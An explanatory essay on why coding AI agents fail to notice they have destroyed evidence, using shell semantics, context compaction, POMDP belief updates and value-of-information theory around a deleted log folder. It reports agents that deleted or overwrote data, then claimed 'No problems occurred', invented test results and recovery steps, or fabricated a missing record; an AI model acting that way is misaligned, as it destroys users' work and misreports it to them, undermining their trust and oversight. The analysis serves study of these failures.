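# Why AI agents fail to notice that they have destroyed evidence they need

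## What an AI agent sees when it deletes or overwrites something

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading their results. People use agents mostly for programming. The agent reads a project's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again. Its commands act on real files, usually with all of the user's privileges, so it can delete or overwrite anything the user could. Sometimes it destroys information that it needs later in the same task. In published incident reports, some agents then carried on as if nothing were missing, and some made things up to cover the gap. Much of the reason is that a destructive command usually returns only a sign that it worked, or no text at all.

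### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. A program around it, the harness, does everything else, including opening files and running programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another call, which can take hundreds of calls.

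After each step, an agent gets back an observation, which may be printed output, an error message, or nothing. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix an error in `main.py`. The model requests `cat main.py`, and the observation is the file's contents. It then requests a patch, and the observation is only a confirmation that the patch was applied. To know what `main.py` now contains, the model has to work it out from the patch or request the file again, because it sees the disk only through observations.

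*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that harnesses offer two kinds of tool for working with files. Built-in tools, which the harness itself implements, read, write and search files. The shell tool runs any command the model writes. The harness returns the command's result, which may not include what the command did to the disk. For example, a build command can run a script that rewrites files elsewhere, and the output may not show any of this.

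An agent's context is the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. Every model has a maximum context length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each round of the loop adds more text. Before the context reaches the limit, most harnesses perform compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working.

### Ordinary ways to lose information

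A step is destructive if, after it runs, some information can no longer be read from where it was stored. Few of the steps below look dramatic, and competent programmers use most of them every day.

- Deleting. The command `rm` removes files, and with the option `-r` it removes a folder and everything beneath it.
- Overwriting. The agent writes a new version of a file over the old one. Zhong and colleagues found agents that had replaced working source code with placeholder stubs, or real data with generated data.
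- Emptying a file by opening it. Many people expect old contents to disappear only as new contents cover them. In the programming language Python, as D'Aprano (2015), in *Opening the file in writing mode*, demonstrates, they disappear the moment a program opens the file for writing. D'Aprano puts "hello world" in a file, opens it again in write mode and writes four x's. The file then holds four x's and nothing else. A mode that edits in place would have left "xxxxo world".
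- Moving several files onto one name. Suppose an agent means to collect three files in a folder called `archive` and moves them there one at a time, but no such folder exists. Under the rules in The Open Group's *mv*, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, `archive` then counts as a file name. The first file becomes `archive`, the second replaces it, and the third replaces the second.
- Resetting a repository. Git, the program in which most software projects keep their history, stores the versions that a programmer has committed, meaning deliberately saved. The manual of Git explains that `git reset --hard` discards all later changes to the files Git tracks, and that untracked files standing in the way are "simply deleted". A gentler option, `--keep`, stops if it would have to touch a file with unsaved changes.
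- Compaction. Here the disk stays as it was and the loss is in the context. Whatever the summary leaves out, the model no longer sees.

The shell has a trap similar to Python's. In the shell, `>` sends a command's output into a file. GNU's manual for Bash, a widely used shell, states that if the file already exists, it is first truncated to zero size, unless the user has turned on the `noclobber` option. So `cat notes.txt > notes.txt` leaves an empty file, even though it looks as if it should copy the file onto itself and change nothing. The shell empties `notes.txt` before `cat` starts reading it. No error appears, because `cat` successfully reads an empty file and prints nothing.

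### Why success is silent

Most of the shell commands above print nothing when they work, by deliberate convention. *Philosophy*, the opening chapter of Eric Raymond's book on Unix programming, lists a Rule of Silence: a program should print nothing when it has nothing surprising to report. Another passage in the book, in the copy hosted by Linuxtopia, traces the habit to the slow printing terminals of 1969, where each needless line wasted the user's time. Raymond also gives a reason that still holds, which is that one program's output often becomes another program's input, and extra messages interfere with that.

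When `rm` succeeds, it normally prints nothing and returns only an exit status, a number that every command leaves when it ends, with zero meaning success. Under The Open Group's (2024) standard, it lists what it removed only if the user adds `-v`, a fairly recent option. It asks for confirmation only if the file is write-protected and a person is at a terminal, or if the user adds `-i`. The option `-f`, which agents and programmers add by habit, turns off these questions and also suppresses the error message for files that don't exist. With `-f`, deleting a file and trying to delete one that never existed therefore both produce no text and an exit status of zero.

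The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that language models have trouble interpreting an empty string, so harnesses state the outcome in words. SWE-agent's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, the documentation of a harness from 2024, gives this wording: "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output." The message gives the model grounds to think the command ran. But it is equally true whether the command removed a temporary file or the only copy of something, and the word "successfully" may not help the model notice the difference.

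Sometimes an agent can't even be sure that its command ran. The thread *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output*, on the support forum of Cursor, another coding agent, reports that the terminal tool may return empty output and exit status zero for a failed command after someone moves, renames or deletes the folder in which the agent is working. An agent that had just deleted its own working folder could therefore keep receiving signs of success.

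The problem remains even when a command prints output. `git reset --hard` normally prints a line naming the commit it has gone back to, and `rm -v` prints the name of every file it removes. Neither prints what was in the files, and it is hard to tell from a name like `app-0312.log` whether anyone will need the contents later.

### The log folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program that imports customer records crashed during the night. The project has a folder, `logs/old`, with forty log files in it. Thirty-nine are routine, and the other contains the only copy of the record that the program was reading when it crashed.

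Suppose an agent is debugging a crash, and its tests fail because the disk is full. It finds a folder of old logs and deletes it with `rm -rf logs/old`. The agent sees either empty output or a message saying the command succeeded. The tests now have enough disk space, and they pass. About twenty steps later, the agent has a theory about the crash and wants to try it on the input that caused the crash, which was in the deleted logs.

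Clearing old logs off a full disk is sensible, and nothing in the observation suggests otherwise. If all forty files had been routine, the agent would have received exactly the same text and the tests would still have passed. The agent can notice a difference only when it looks for the crashing record, after the folder is already gone.

### Erased, needed, reported

People who describe such a case tend to write that the agent "didn't notice". That can mean at least three things.

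The agent may not know that it erased anything. In the log example it knows, or could know, because the `rm` command is in its context. It would be less likely to know if it had run a cleanup script whose name didn't mention the logs, or if it had moved all forty files to the same filename, each overwriting the last, and believed they were safe in an archive. In those cases, a list of the files each command changed would directly fix the problem.

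An agent may know what it erased but not that it would need it later. This is what goes wrong in the log folder. A list of changed files might not help, because the agent could read "forty files deleted from `logs/old`" and agree that it had meant to delete them. It doesn't know that one of the forty held the crashing record, and it doesn't foresee that a later step will need that record.

Or the agent may know both and not say so. Bolin notes that every turn of the Codex loop ends with a message to the user. If the agent writes "I fixed the import crash" and doesn't mention the deleted logs, a user who hasn't read the commands has no reason to ask about the logs. An instruction to report every deletion could help, though only for deletions the agent is aware of.

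Zhong and colleagues cite an agent that wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The agent may not have known the file was gone, may have thought it worthless, or may have known it mattered and kept quiet. These three cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because in each one the transcript can show the agent carrying on as before. An apology is more informative, because an agent that apologises for a deletion has evidently recognised by then both the deletion and the harm.

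### Confabulation and lying

An agent has more trouble continuing when the next step requires the lost contents. Suppose the user asks for a test that feeds the program the record that crashed it. An honest agent would report that the record is gone. Another might make up a record with a customer name and a malformed date, and add a comment that reads "record from the crash log". The made-up record looks right because malformed dates do crash import programs.

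This is confabulation, which means inventing plausible contents for something the agent cannot read and not marking them as invented. The same test would have been reasonable if the comment had read "the original record is lost, this is a guess at it".

To lie is to say something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. An agent can confabulate without that belief or intent. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and a plausible record is a likely continuation of "record from the crash log" whether or not the model represents anywhere that the real record is missing. In both cases the user gets a test that checks the wrong thing, but the remedies differ, because telling an agent to be truthful will not stop it from inventing a record if it does not detect that it is inventing one.

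Incident reports seldom establish whether an agent knowingly deceived the user or confabulated. Zhong and colleagues sort agents' reactions into staying unaware, apologising and lying, and their examples of lying include fake test results and made-up recovery steps. They base these labels on what the agents wrote and did. Some of the agents may have known they were deceiving the user, but the made-up recovery steps could just as well be confabulation.

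### Why reading a file first only delays the loss

Deleting a file does no immediate harm if the agent has just read it. If the agent had printed the fortieth log before clearing the folder, the crashing record would still have been in its context, and it could have copied the record into a test.

This protection depends first on how much the agent read. SWE-agent's file viewer displays 100 lines at a time, because its designers found that this worked best, and its search command lists only the names of files that contain a match. An agent can open a log of several thousand lines, read only the top, and never have the crucial record in its context.

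After that, the agent can refer back to what it saw only while the observation stays in its context. Long outputs from many steps back are among the first things a harness cuts. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code compresses large tool outputs before it resorts to a full summary, and another agent, OpenCode, can drop the outputs of old tool calls. Codex asks the model to summarise the entire conversation and continues from the summary. This is harmless in ordinary work, because the agent can reopen a file if the summary lacks a detail. But if the file has been deleted, the context holds the last copy the agent can see, and compaction removes that copy without any command touching a file.

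Another copy often exists, because many harnesses save the full transcript of a session to disk, including log contents. The loop does not feed the transcript back to the model, mainly because of cost. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues using Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, generating a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost about 13 dollars and take around 26 minutes for each query. So the agent works from the summary and has no particular reason to open the transcript file.

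The same researchers measured how much a summary can lose. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, and then asked the model 200 times whether a given address had been on the list. They had told it in the compaction prompt to expect such questions. In three runs the model got between 50 and 56 percent of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list still in context it got 2 percent wrong. The test was hard because no short text can hold 15,000 arbitrary addresses, but a standard data structure of the same size would have given wrong answers to only about a third of the questions. A single crashing record is a few lines long and would fit in any summary. Whether the model includes it depends on whether the record seems important during compaction, and the agent that cleared the log folder did not know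 that the record was important.

The summaries described the list in general terms (phishing pages, Canadian hockey, genealogy sites). One included a warning that the model would have to guess from whether an address "looks like" it belonged, and that many answers would be wrong. The answers could only be yes or no, so they left no room for that warning. A summary of the crash log could likewise keep "several import errors, mostly malformed dates" and drop the record itself. An agent that later needs the record would then have just enough information to invent a convincing one.

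## Theory of why erasing evidence gives no warning

The agent that deleted `logs/old` got the same output it would have got for deleting forty worthless files. By the rules of probability, even a perfect reasoner should learn nothing from that output about whether the files mattered, so an agent can reason correctly and still get no warning. But a perfect reasoner would not then make up the missing record, so the lack of warning can explain only part of what agents do.

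### Acting in a world seen only in part

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot's moves sometimes fail and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, so it has to infer its position from what it has done and seen. An AI agent has to infer the contents of a disk in much the same way.

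A POMDP consists of:

- states $s$, the ways the world might be;
- actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- observations $o$, with probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$ of seeing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward for each action in each state, which expresses what the agent is meant to achieve.

Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, which gives each state a probability. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

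$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states in which the agent was likely to see what it saw. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it doesn't see the goal. It now assigns the four squares probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal from seeing only blank squares,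 because a move east from the second square would probably have shown it the goal. An unremarkable observation is informative when some state of the world would probably have produced a different one.

### A silent success leaves the belief where it was

The log folder either matters, meaning that a later step will need something in it, or it doesn't. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the folder mattering. It runs `rm -rf logs/old` and reads that the command succeeded.

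The deletion removes the folder in both cases and doesn't change whether the folder mattered, so the prediction step leaves 0.2 and 0.8. The command is as likely to succeed in one case as in the other. If that likelihood is 1, the new belief is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

If the terminal reports success only 95 percent of the time, 0.95 appears in every term and cancels. The belief stays at 0.2 as long as the two likelihoods are equal.

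*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) proves a related theorem about POMDPs. If two states give the same observations, and every earlier state is equally likely to lead to either, a correct reasoner always ends up giving them equal probability. The two log cases don't meet the second condition, since a folder that mattered before the deletion can't become one that didn't, so their probabilities stay at the original ratio of one to four. In both situations, Bayes' rule doesn't rule out either possibility without evidence that distinguishes them.

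The agent then runs the tests. In the example as first told, the tests pass once the disk has space, whatever was in the folder, so passing is no more informative than the deletion was. But suppose the tests do depend on the logs a little. If the folder mattered, a run fails half the time, perhaps because half of all runs replay an old log. If it didn't matter, the run never fails. A pass then gives

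$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11.$$

Of a hundred such deletions, twenty would destroy something that a later step needs, and eighty would be harmless. The tests would fail in ten of the twenty harmful cases and pass in the other ninety cases, including ten real losses. In those ten, the agent reasons correctly and becomes more confident that it did no harm, even though the evidence is gone. A second pass would lower the agent's estimated probability of harm to about 0.06 if its chance of failing is independent of the first result. Repeating a test that always gives the same result would leave the estimate unchanged.

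The assumption that deletion is equally likely to succeed whether or not a folder matters can fail. Suppose the owners of important folders had protected three in ten of them so that deletion would produce an error. Success would then be slightly more likely for a folder that didn't matter, and seeing it would lower the agent's belief that the folder mattered from 0.2 to about 0.15. When success is informative, it will often be reassuring in this way, because people protect what they value. A tool that failed more often on worthless files would have the opposite effect, but there seems to be little reason to build one.

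After the deletion, the agent should search for a backup if the folder mattered and carry on if it didn't, but its observation is the same in both cases. With a belief of 0.2 or 0.11 that the folder mattered, carrying on may well be the better choice. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states that look the same but call for different actions. An agent with no memory can still reach its goal there by choosing at random, because it can try again after a wrong choice. The agent that deleted the folder can't undo the deletion and try again.

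The agent may not trace a later failure back to the deletion either. Zhang and Liu point out in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that an action's effects in a POMDP are not fully visible at the next step, so they are hard to separate from the effects of later actions. By the time a test fails because a log is missing, the agent may have edited a dozen source files, and any of those edits could be the cause.

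### Why looking again does not help

Inspecting the folder before the deletion would have resolved the agent's uncertainty, but inspecting it afterward cannot. Kaelbling and colleagues note that every action in a POMDP both changes the world and provides information, in differing amounts. Printing a log changes almost nothing and gives the agent a lot of information, while `rm` does the reverse. The benefit of looking first, weighed against the effort it takes, is called the value of information.

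Erasure gives no warning because it is many-to-one. Suppose a file contains either the crashing record or a routine one, and the agent empties it. The two possible earlier states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both lead to the same later state $s'$, an empty file. However the agent then inspects the file, the probability of each observation depends only on $s'$, so it is the same whether the earlier state was $s_1$ or $s_2$. No inspection can therefore change the agent's belief about which record the file held. This result is stronger than the one about `rm`, which covered only a single uninformative message.

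Computer scientists call such a step logically irreversible. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) defines it as a step to a state that could also have been reached from a different state. The idea comes from the physics of computing, where Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that merging two states of a computer must increase the disorder of its surroundings, usually by releasing heat. An agent looking for a log can't use that heat, but the definition still applies to agents.

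*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) adds that two paths can also merge without explicit erasure, when a program reaches the same instruction from two different places. Similarly, an agent that finds no folder called `logs/old` may have deleted it, or the folder may never have existed. The disk looks the same either way, so the agent can find out which happened only from a trace elsewhere, such as the `rm` command in its context.

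Some deletions are reversible in this sense. Bennett's example is erasing one of two copies known to be identical, which is the reverse of copying. In his notation, copying $x$ into an empty register $y$ is $y := y + x$, and erasing the copy is $y := y - x$. The second step leaves zero only if the two are equal. An agent that deletes a folder because there is a backup relies on the same condition. A backup made before the crash fails this condition because it lacks the folder's record of the crash, which the agent needs.

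Bennett also points out that any computation can run as a series of reversible steps if it can save a copy of its input. For an agent, this amounts to copying a folder before clearing it. Because the agent is clearing the folder to free space on a full disk, it has to put the copy somewhere else.

### Two histories, one summary

Compaction loses information in the same way. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, write $H$ for the history of a session and $C(H)$ for its summary. Since the summary drops details, there can be two different histories with

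$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Suppose that the crashing record had the date 31 February in $H_1$ and an empty date field in $H_2$, and that the summary of both is "import errors, mostly malformed dates". The model then receives identical text in both cases, so if the next step needs the exact record, even a better model couldn't recover the difference from that text. Chai and colleagues stress that the choice of what to keep comes before anyone knows which details later steps will need.

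A summary of $n$ bits can distinguish at most $2^n$ histories. In the test by Tirmazi and colleagues with 15,000 web addresses, the full list took up 7,280 kilobits and each summary about 14, so a vast number of different lists must share any one summary. Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that compaction is equivalent to a problem in communication theory, in which one person must send another a single message before learning what the other will ask. A summary must therefore be at least as long as the message needed for the same accuracy, however capable the model that reads it. Repeated compaction can't restore lost information and can lose more, because each summary is made from the one before.

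Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, turn this into a minimum error rate. In a simplified form, suppose the right answer is one of $N$ equally likely ones, and the summary carries at most $B$ bits of information about it. Then the chance of a wrong answer is at least

$$\frac{\log_2 N - B - 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

If the crashing record could be any of about a million, $\log_2 N$ is 20. A summary that carries 5 bits about which record it was, enough to rule out all but about one in 32 of them, leaves at least a 70 percent chance of identifying the wrong record. If the summary includes the record itself, this minimum no longer applies.

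Unlike overwriting, compaction often leaves the full history on disk. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a harness that uses this history. It keeps a short account of the agent's current conclusions in the context and archives every past action and observation, linking each conclusion to the observations behind it. In their example, an agent inspects a system at step 6, forms a theory, makes a change and marks the work as complete. The observation from step 6 then leaves the context. When a check fails at step 24, the harness brings the observation back into the context.

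They tested this on 150 programming tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, running each version three times. The agent solved 80.0 percent of the tasks when the harness could bring back only observations linked to current work. It solved 86.9 percent, at almost the same cost, when the harness could also bring back observations linked to finished work. Old observations that had seemed no longer needed were evidently still useful in some tasks.

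This remedy has two limits in the log folder example. The harness brings back evidence about finished work only when it detects a failure or the model reopens that work, and a command that succeeds silently triggers neither. The archive also holds only what the agent observed, so if the agent deleted the logs without reading them, the archive contains the `rm` command and its empty output but not the logs' contents.

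### What can still reveal a loss

The many-to-one argument applies only to one place, such as a file or a summary. The rest of the world may still differ depending on what was there, and observing that difference can change the agent's belief. There are three main ways this can happen.

One way to discover the loss is from a copy elsewhere, such as a committed version in Git, a backup or a printed log still in the context. The copy can also be used to repair the loss. But the agent has to know about the copy or look for it, and nothing in the output of `rm` prompts it to look.

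A list of what existed, such as the output of an earlier `ls` still in the context, is less powerful. By comparing the list with the disk, the agent can tell that `app-0312.log` is missing, but not what was in it. The agent would also miss a file whose contents had changed under the same name. A list of checksums (short codes calculated from each file's contents) would let it detect that change, but not restore the file.

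The remaining possibility is that a later step tries to read the item. If the file is gone, the agent gets an error, which is often the first observation affected by the deletion. But "No such file" could also mean that the path was mistyped or that the file never existed. An agent that still has its `rm` command in context can work out the cause. If compaction has dropped the command, the agent may reasonably conclude that it got the path wrong.

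Reading a file is a much less reliable way to discover lost evidence after an overwrite than after a deletion. Trying to read a deleted file produces an error message, but an overwritten file opens without one. An emptied file looks like a log from a night with little activity, and a file full of placeholder data looks normal, so the agent gets a positive sign that all is well.

### A missing alarm and unfounded confidence

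The lack of warning explains why the agent's concern does not rise after the deletion. It doesn't explain why the agent thought the deletion was safe enough, since the probability of 0.2 was there before the command ran. Nor does it justify leaving the deletion out of the final message. After the tests pass, an ideal reasoner still thinks there is about one chance in nine that it has destroyed something important. That chance may be too small to justify stopping work, but it is large enough that the agent should tell the user about the deletion.

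It explains even less why an agent would invent evidence. Suppose the import program handles 10,000 customer records, and the agent has no idea which of them caused the crash. An ideal reasoner would give each record a probability of one in 10,000, both before and after the deletion. An agent that writes down one record and labels it "from the crash log" is presenting a guess with a one in 10,000 chance of being right as certain. The observations don't support that confidence, so it must come from somewhere else.

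Language models may not keep beliefs in the required sense. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that an agent's model holds no explicit probabilities from one step to the next, only a growing text, and that two texts that should lead to the same belief can lead it to different actions. If so, Bayes' rule is a standard for judging the agent, not a description of how it works. For example, the word "successfully" in a harness's message might make a real model more confident, though it should make no difference.

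They tested this on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. Opening a door after one sound loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two sounds that agree gains about 6.7. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, opened a door after a single sound in all forty games and chose correctly in 32. Keeping notes on its beliefs in ordinary language did not make it act on its uncertainty, and its results were exactly the same. When a separate program calculated the probabilities and gave the model only those, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38 games. Forty games are too few to say much about the difference in wins, and in a larger task with 64 possible states, no method scored clearly better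 than the others.

Training may also teach models to fill gaps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. A model that has learned to do well under the first rule may therefore make up a missing record when it should report that the record is gone.

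Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, find a cause of hallucination that would remain even with perfect training. They consider facts with no pattern to them, such as phone numbers, and a model with too little memory to store them all exactly. They prove that the best such model, under the usual measure of training error, gives high confidence to all the true facts and exactly the same confidence to some false ones, rather than being vaguely unsure about everything. Small models trained on random strings showed the same tendency, as did larger models further trained on book numbers. The theorem concerns facts that a model stores during training, whereas an agent can read a log from disk, so Guo and Li expect access to outside information to ease the problem. Deleting the log removes that access and leaves the model with only its memory, which never held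 the record.

These accounts don't mean that a model will always invent an answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. A model may therefore represent some of the required uncertainty internally without expressing it in the text it writes.

The compaction test by Tirmazi and colleagues shows that lost information has little influence on what replaces it. In one run, the model rejected 97 percent of the addresses that had been on the list and accepted 4 percent of those that hadn't. In another, it rejected 63 percent of the listed addresses and accepted 48 percent of the unlisted ones. The model was guessing in both runs, so its tendency to answer yes or no can't have come from knowledge of the list.

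## Theory of why the worth of evidence is hard to judge before it is erased

The agent needed to find out whether the log folder mattered before running `rm`, because the command's output couldn't show that. The agent could have opened the logs, copied them somewhere else or left them alone. Decision theory offers a short calculation for comparing these choices, but it depends on a small probability that the agent has almost no way to estimate.

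### What a look is worth

Looking helps only if it might change what the agent does. An agent that would clear the folder whatever it found inside gains nothing by opening it. The value of information is the expected improvement from seeing something before choosing. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define it for a POMDP in roughly this form:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,\max_a Q(b^o, a) \;-\; \max_a Q(b, a)$$

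Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $b^o$ is its belief after observing $o$, and $Q(b,a)$ is the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible from then on. In the first term, the agent observes $o$ before picking the best action, while in the second it picks without observing $o$.

This quantity is never negative. Let $a^*$ be the best action without looking. The agent could look, disregard what it saw and take $a^*$ anyway. Its possible beliefs after looking average out to its belief before looking, so on average this earns $Q(b,a^*)$, and the difference is zero. Choosing the best action for each observation does at least as well.

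The formula leaves out the cost of inspection. In *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019) study when to inspect ageing structures such as port decks, and subtract that cost to get a net value. They prove that an optimal decision-maker always accepts an informative inspection if it is free. They also warn that more information need not help a decision-maker whose policy is only locally optimal, as is usual in infrastructure maintenance. Every check takes an AI agent time and compute, and the agent may misuse what it finds.

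### The log folder in minutes

Suppose clearing `logs/old` saves an agent the 2 minutes it would take to find disk space elsewhere. If a later step needs a deleted log, the agent has to spend 200 minutes reproducing the crash. Opening the logs before deleting them takes 1 minute and shows whether any of them matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a later step needs one of the logs.

Clearing the folder without looking is worth $2 - 200p$ minutes, and leaving it alone is worth 0. An agent that looks first spends 1 minute and clears the folder only if no log matters, which is worth $-1 + 2(1-p) = 1 - 2p$. Looking first is better when $198p > 1$, which means when $p$ is above about 0.5 percent, or one in 200.

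The agent can also copy the data to another disk before clearing it. If making the copy takes 0.1 minutes and restoring from it takes 1 minute, this option is worth $1.9 - p$. It is better than clearing without looking once $p$ exceeds about 1 in 2,000, and for any $p$ it is better than looking first.

| Expected minutes saved | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
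| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear it blind | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0 | −38 |
| Look, then decide | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Copy, then clear | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.89 | 1.70 |

The last column uses the belief of 0.2 from the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule. With these values, an ideal reasoner with that belief would never have run the command. An agent that clears the folder without checking it, when it could have copied it, is either acting as if $p$ were below one in 2,000 or hasn't considered the question at all.

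A look that took no time would be worth $198p$ minutes for any $p$ up to 1 percent. Its value peaks at 1.98 minutes when $p$ is exactly 1 percent, where the agent has no preference between clearing the folder and leaving it. Above 1 percent the value declines slowly, because the agent would have left the folder alone anyway, and a look can only help by showing that the folder is safe to clear, which saves 2 minutes.

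### Keeping the choice open

The agent could also postpone the decision until the end of the debugging session, when it will know whether it needed a log. If the folder still exists, it can act on that knowledge. Economists worked out the value of such a delay for natural resources. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study choices that permanently destroy something while its future benefits are still uncertain.

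Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve or develop a tract of land, and development is permanent. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown $\theta$, which becomes known when that period begins. Write $B(0,\theta)$ for the second-period benefit of preserved land and $B(1,\theta)$ for that of developed land. If the land is still intact, waiting for $\theta$ before choosing is better than fixing the choice in advance by

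$$E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

This is the quasi-option value, and like the value of information, it can't be negative. Fisher interprets it as the value of information conditional on not having developed the land yet. A person who developed in the first period also learns $\theta$, but can no longer act on it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Preserving it in both periods yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while preserving it now and converting it to farmland later yields 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to preserve the forest in both periods yields 190 on average. Preserving it now and deciding what to do later, once its value is known, yields 230 on average. The difference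 of 40 is the quasi-option value.

For the log folder, the same calculation gives $198p$ minutes when $p$ is below 1 percent, which equals the value of a free look. The agent gets the same information from the rest of the task instead of from reading the logs. The two values are not always equal. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision, but bounded by it. In Fisher's model, the option value is at least as large as the value of information. Some of Hanemann's conclusions change when the developer can choose any amount of development, and an agent that can delete a few logs and keep the rest is in a similar position.

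*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more always understates the case for preserving. It also quotes Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action can still be the right one. At a $p$ of 0.01 percent, keeping the folder until the end of the session is worth about a second, and running tests on a full disk would waste more time than that.

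Sometimes the irreversible act itself provides the information. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where only drilling shows whether a structure holds enough oil to sell. This strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how many wells it takes to find out. The full disk is partly similar, because the tests can't run until the agent frees some space, and their results may show which logs it needs. That is a good reason to clear something, but clearing a cache that the agent can rebuild might be enough.

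People do seem to respond to the prospect of learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), subjects made a portfolio decision and then an investment decision. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information later will commit less now. An agent that doesn't consider what it will know twenty steps later lacks this reason to commit less.

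### A small probability with no record behind it

All of these thresholds are 1 percent or lower. A programmer who says an old log folder is "almost certainly" safe to delete might mean anything from a one in fifty chance of harm to a one in ten thousand chance. At one in fifty, clearing blind loses 2 minutes on average, and at one in ten thousand it is the best choice in the table.

Experience would help only if there were a lot of it. Suppose that one folder in 200 contains something that a later step needs. An agent that clears a hundred such folders has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no harm, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of whether $p$ is above or below the threshold for looking. For the copying threshold of one in 2,000, a clean record of a thousand deletions is just as weak. Most agents have even less to go on, because a new session usually starts without a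 tally of earlier deletions and their consequences. Even a tally would omit any loss that nobody traced back to a deletion.

The size of the loss is also uncertain, and it affects the threshold just as much. If losing the log wasted 2,000 minutes, copying it would be better than clearing it unchecked once the chance of needing it reached about 1 in 20,000.

Clearing a folder that turns out to be needed loses far more time than copying a worthless one. The needless copy takes 0.1 minutes. An agent that clears the folder without copying it loses 1.89 minutes on average when the true $p$ is 1 percent, and almost 40 when it is 20 percent. So where copying is this quick, the agent doesn't need a good estimate of $p$. It has to judge what the evidence is worth only where copying takes much longer or is impossible.

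### Needs that arise later

The value of a log depends on questions that no one has asked yet. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop a decision theory that defines the value of stored information as the loss it lets an agent avoid in later tasks. In one of their examples, an agent has a history of $n$ independent yes-or-no facts and will later be asked about one of them. It needs to save only one bit if it hears the question first, but if it has to save before then, it needs all $n$ bits to be sure of answering. Similarly, an agent with forty logs could delete thirty-nine if it knew which record caused the crash, but it doesn't know this when it is deciding what to delete, so it would have to keep all forty.

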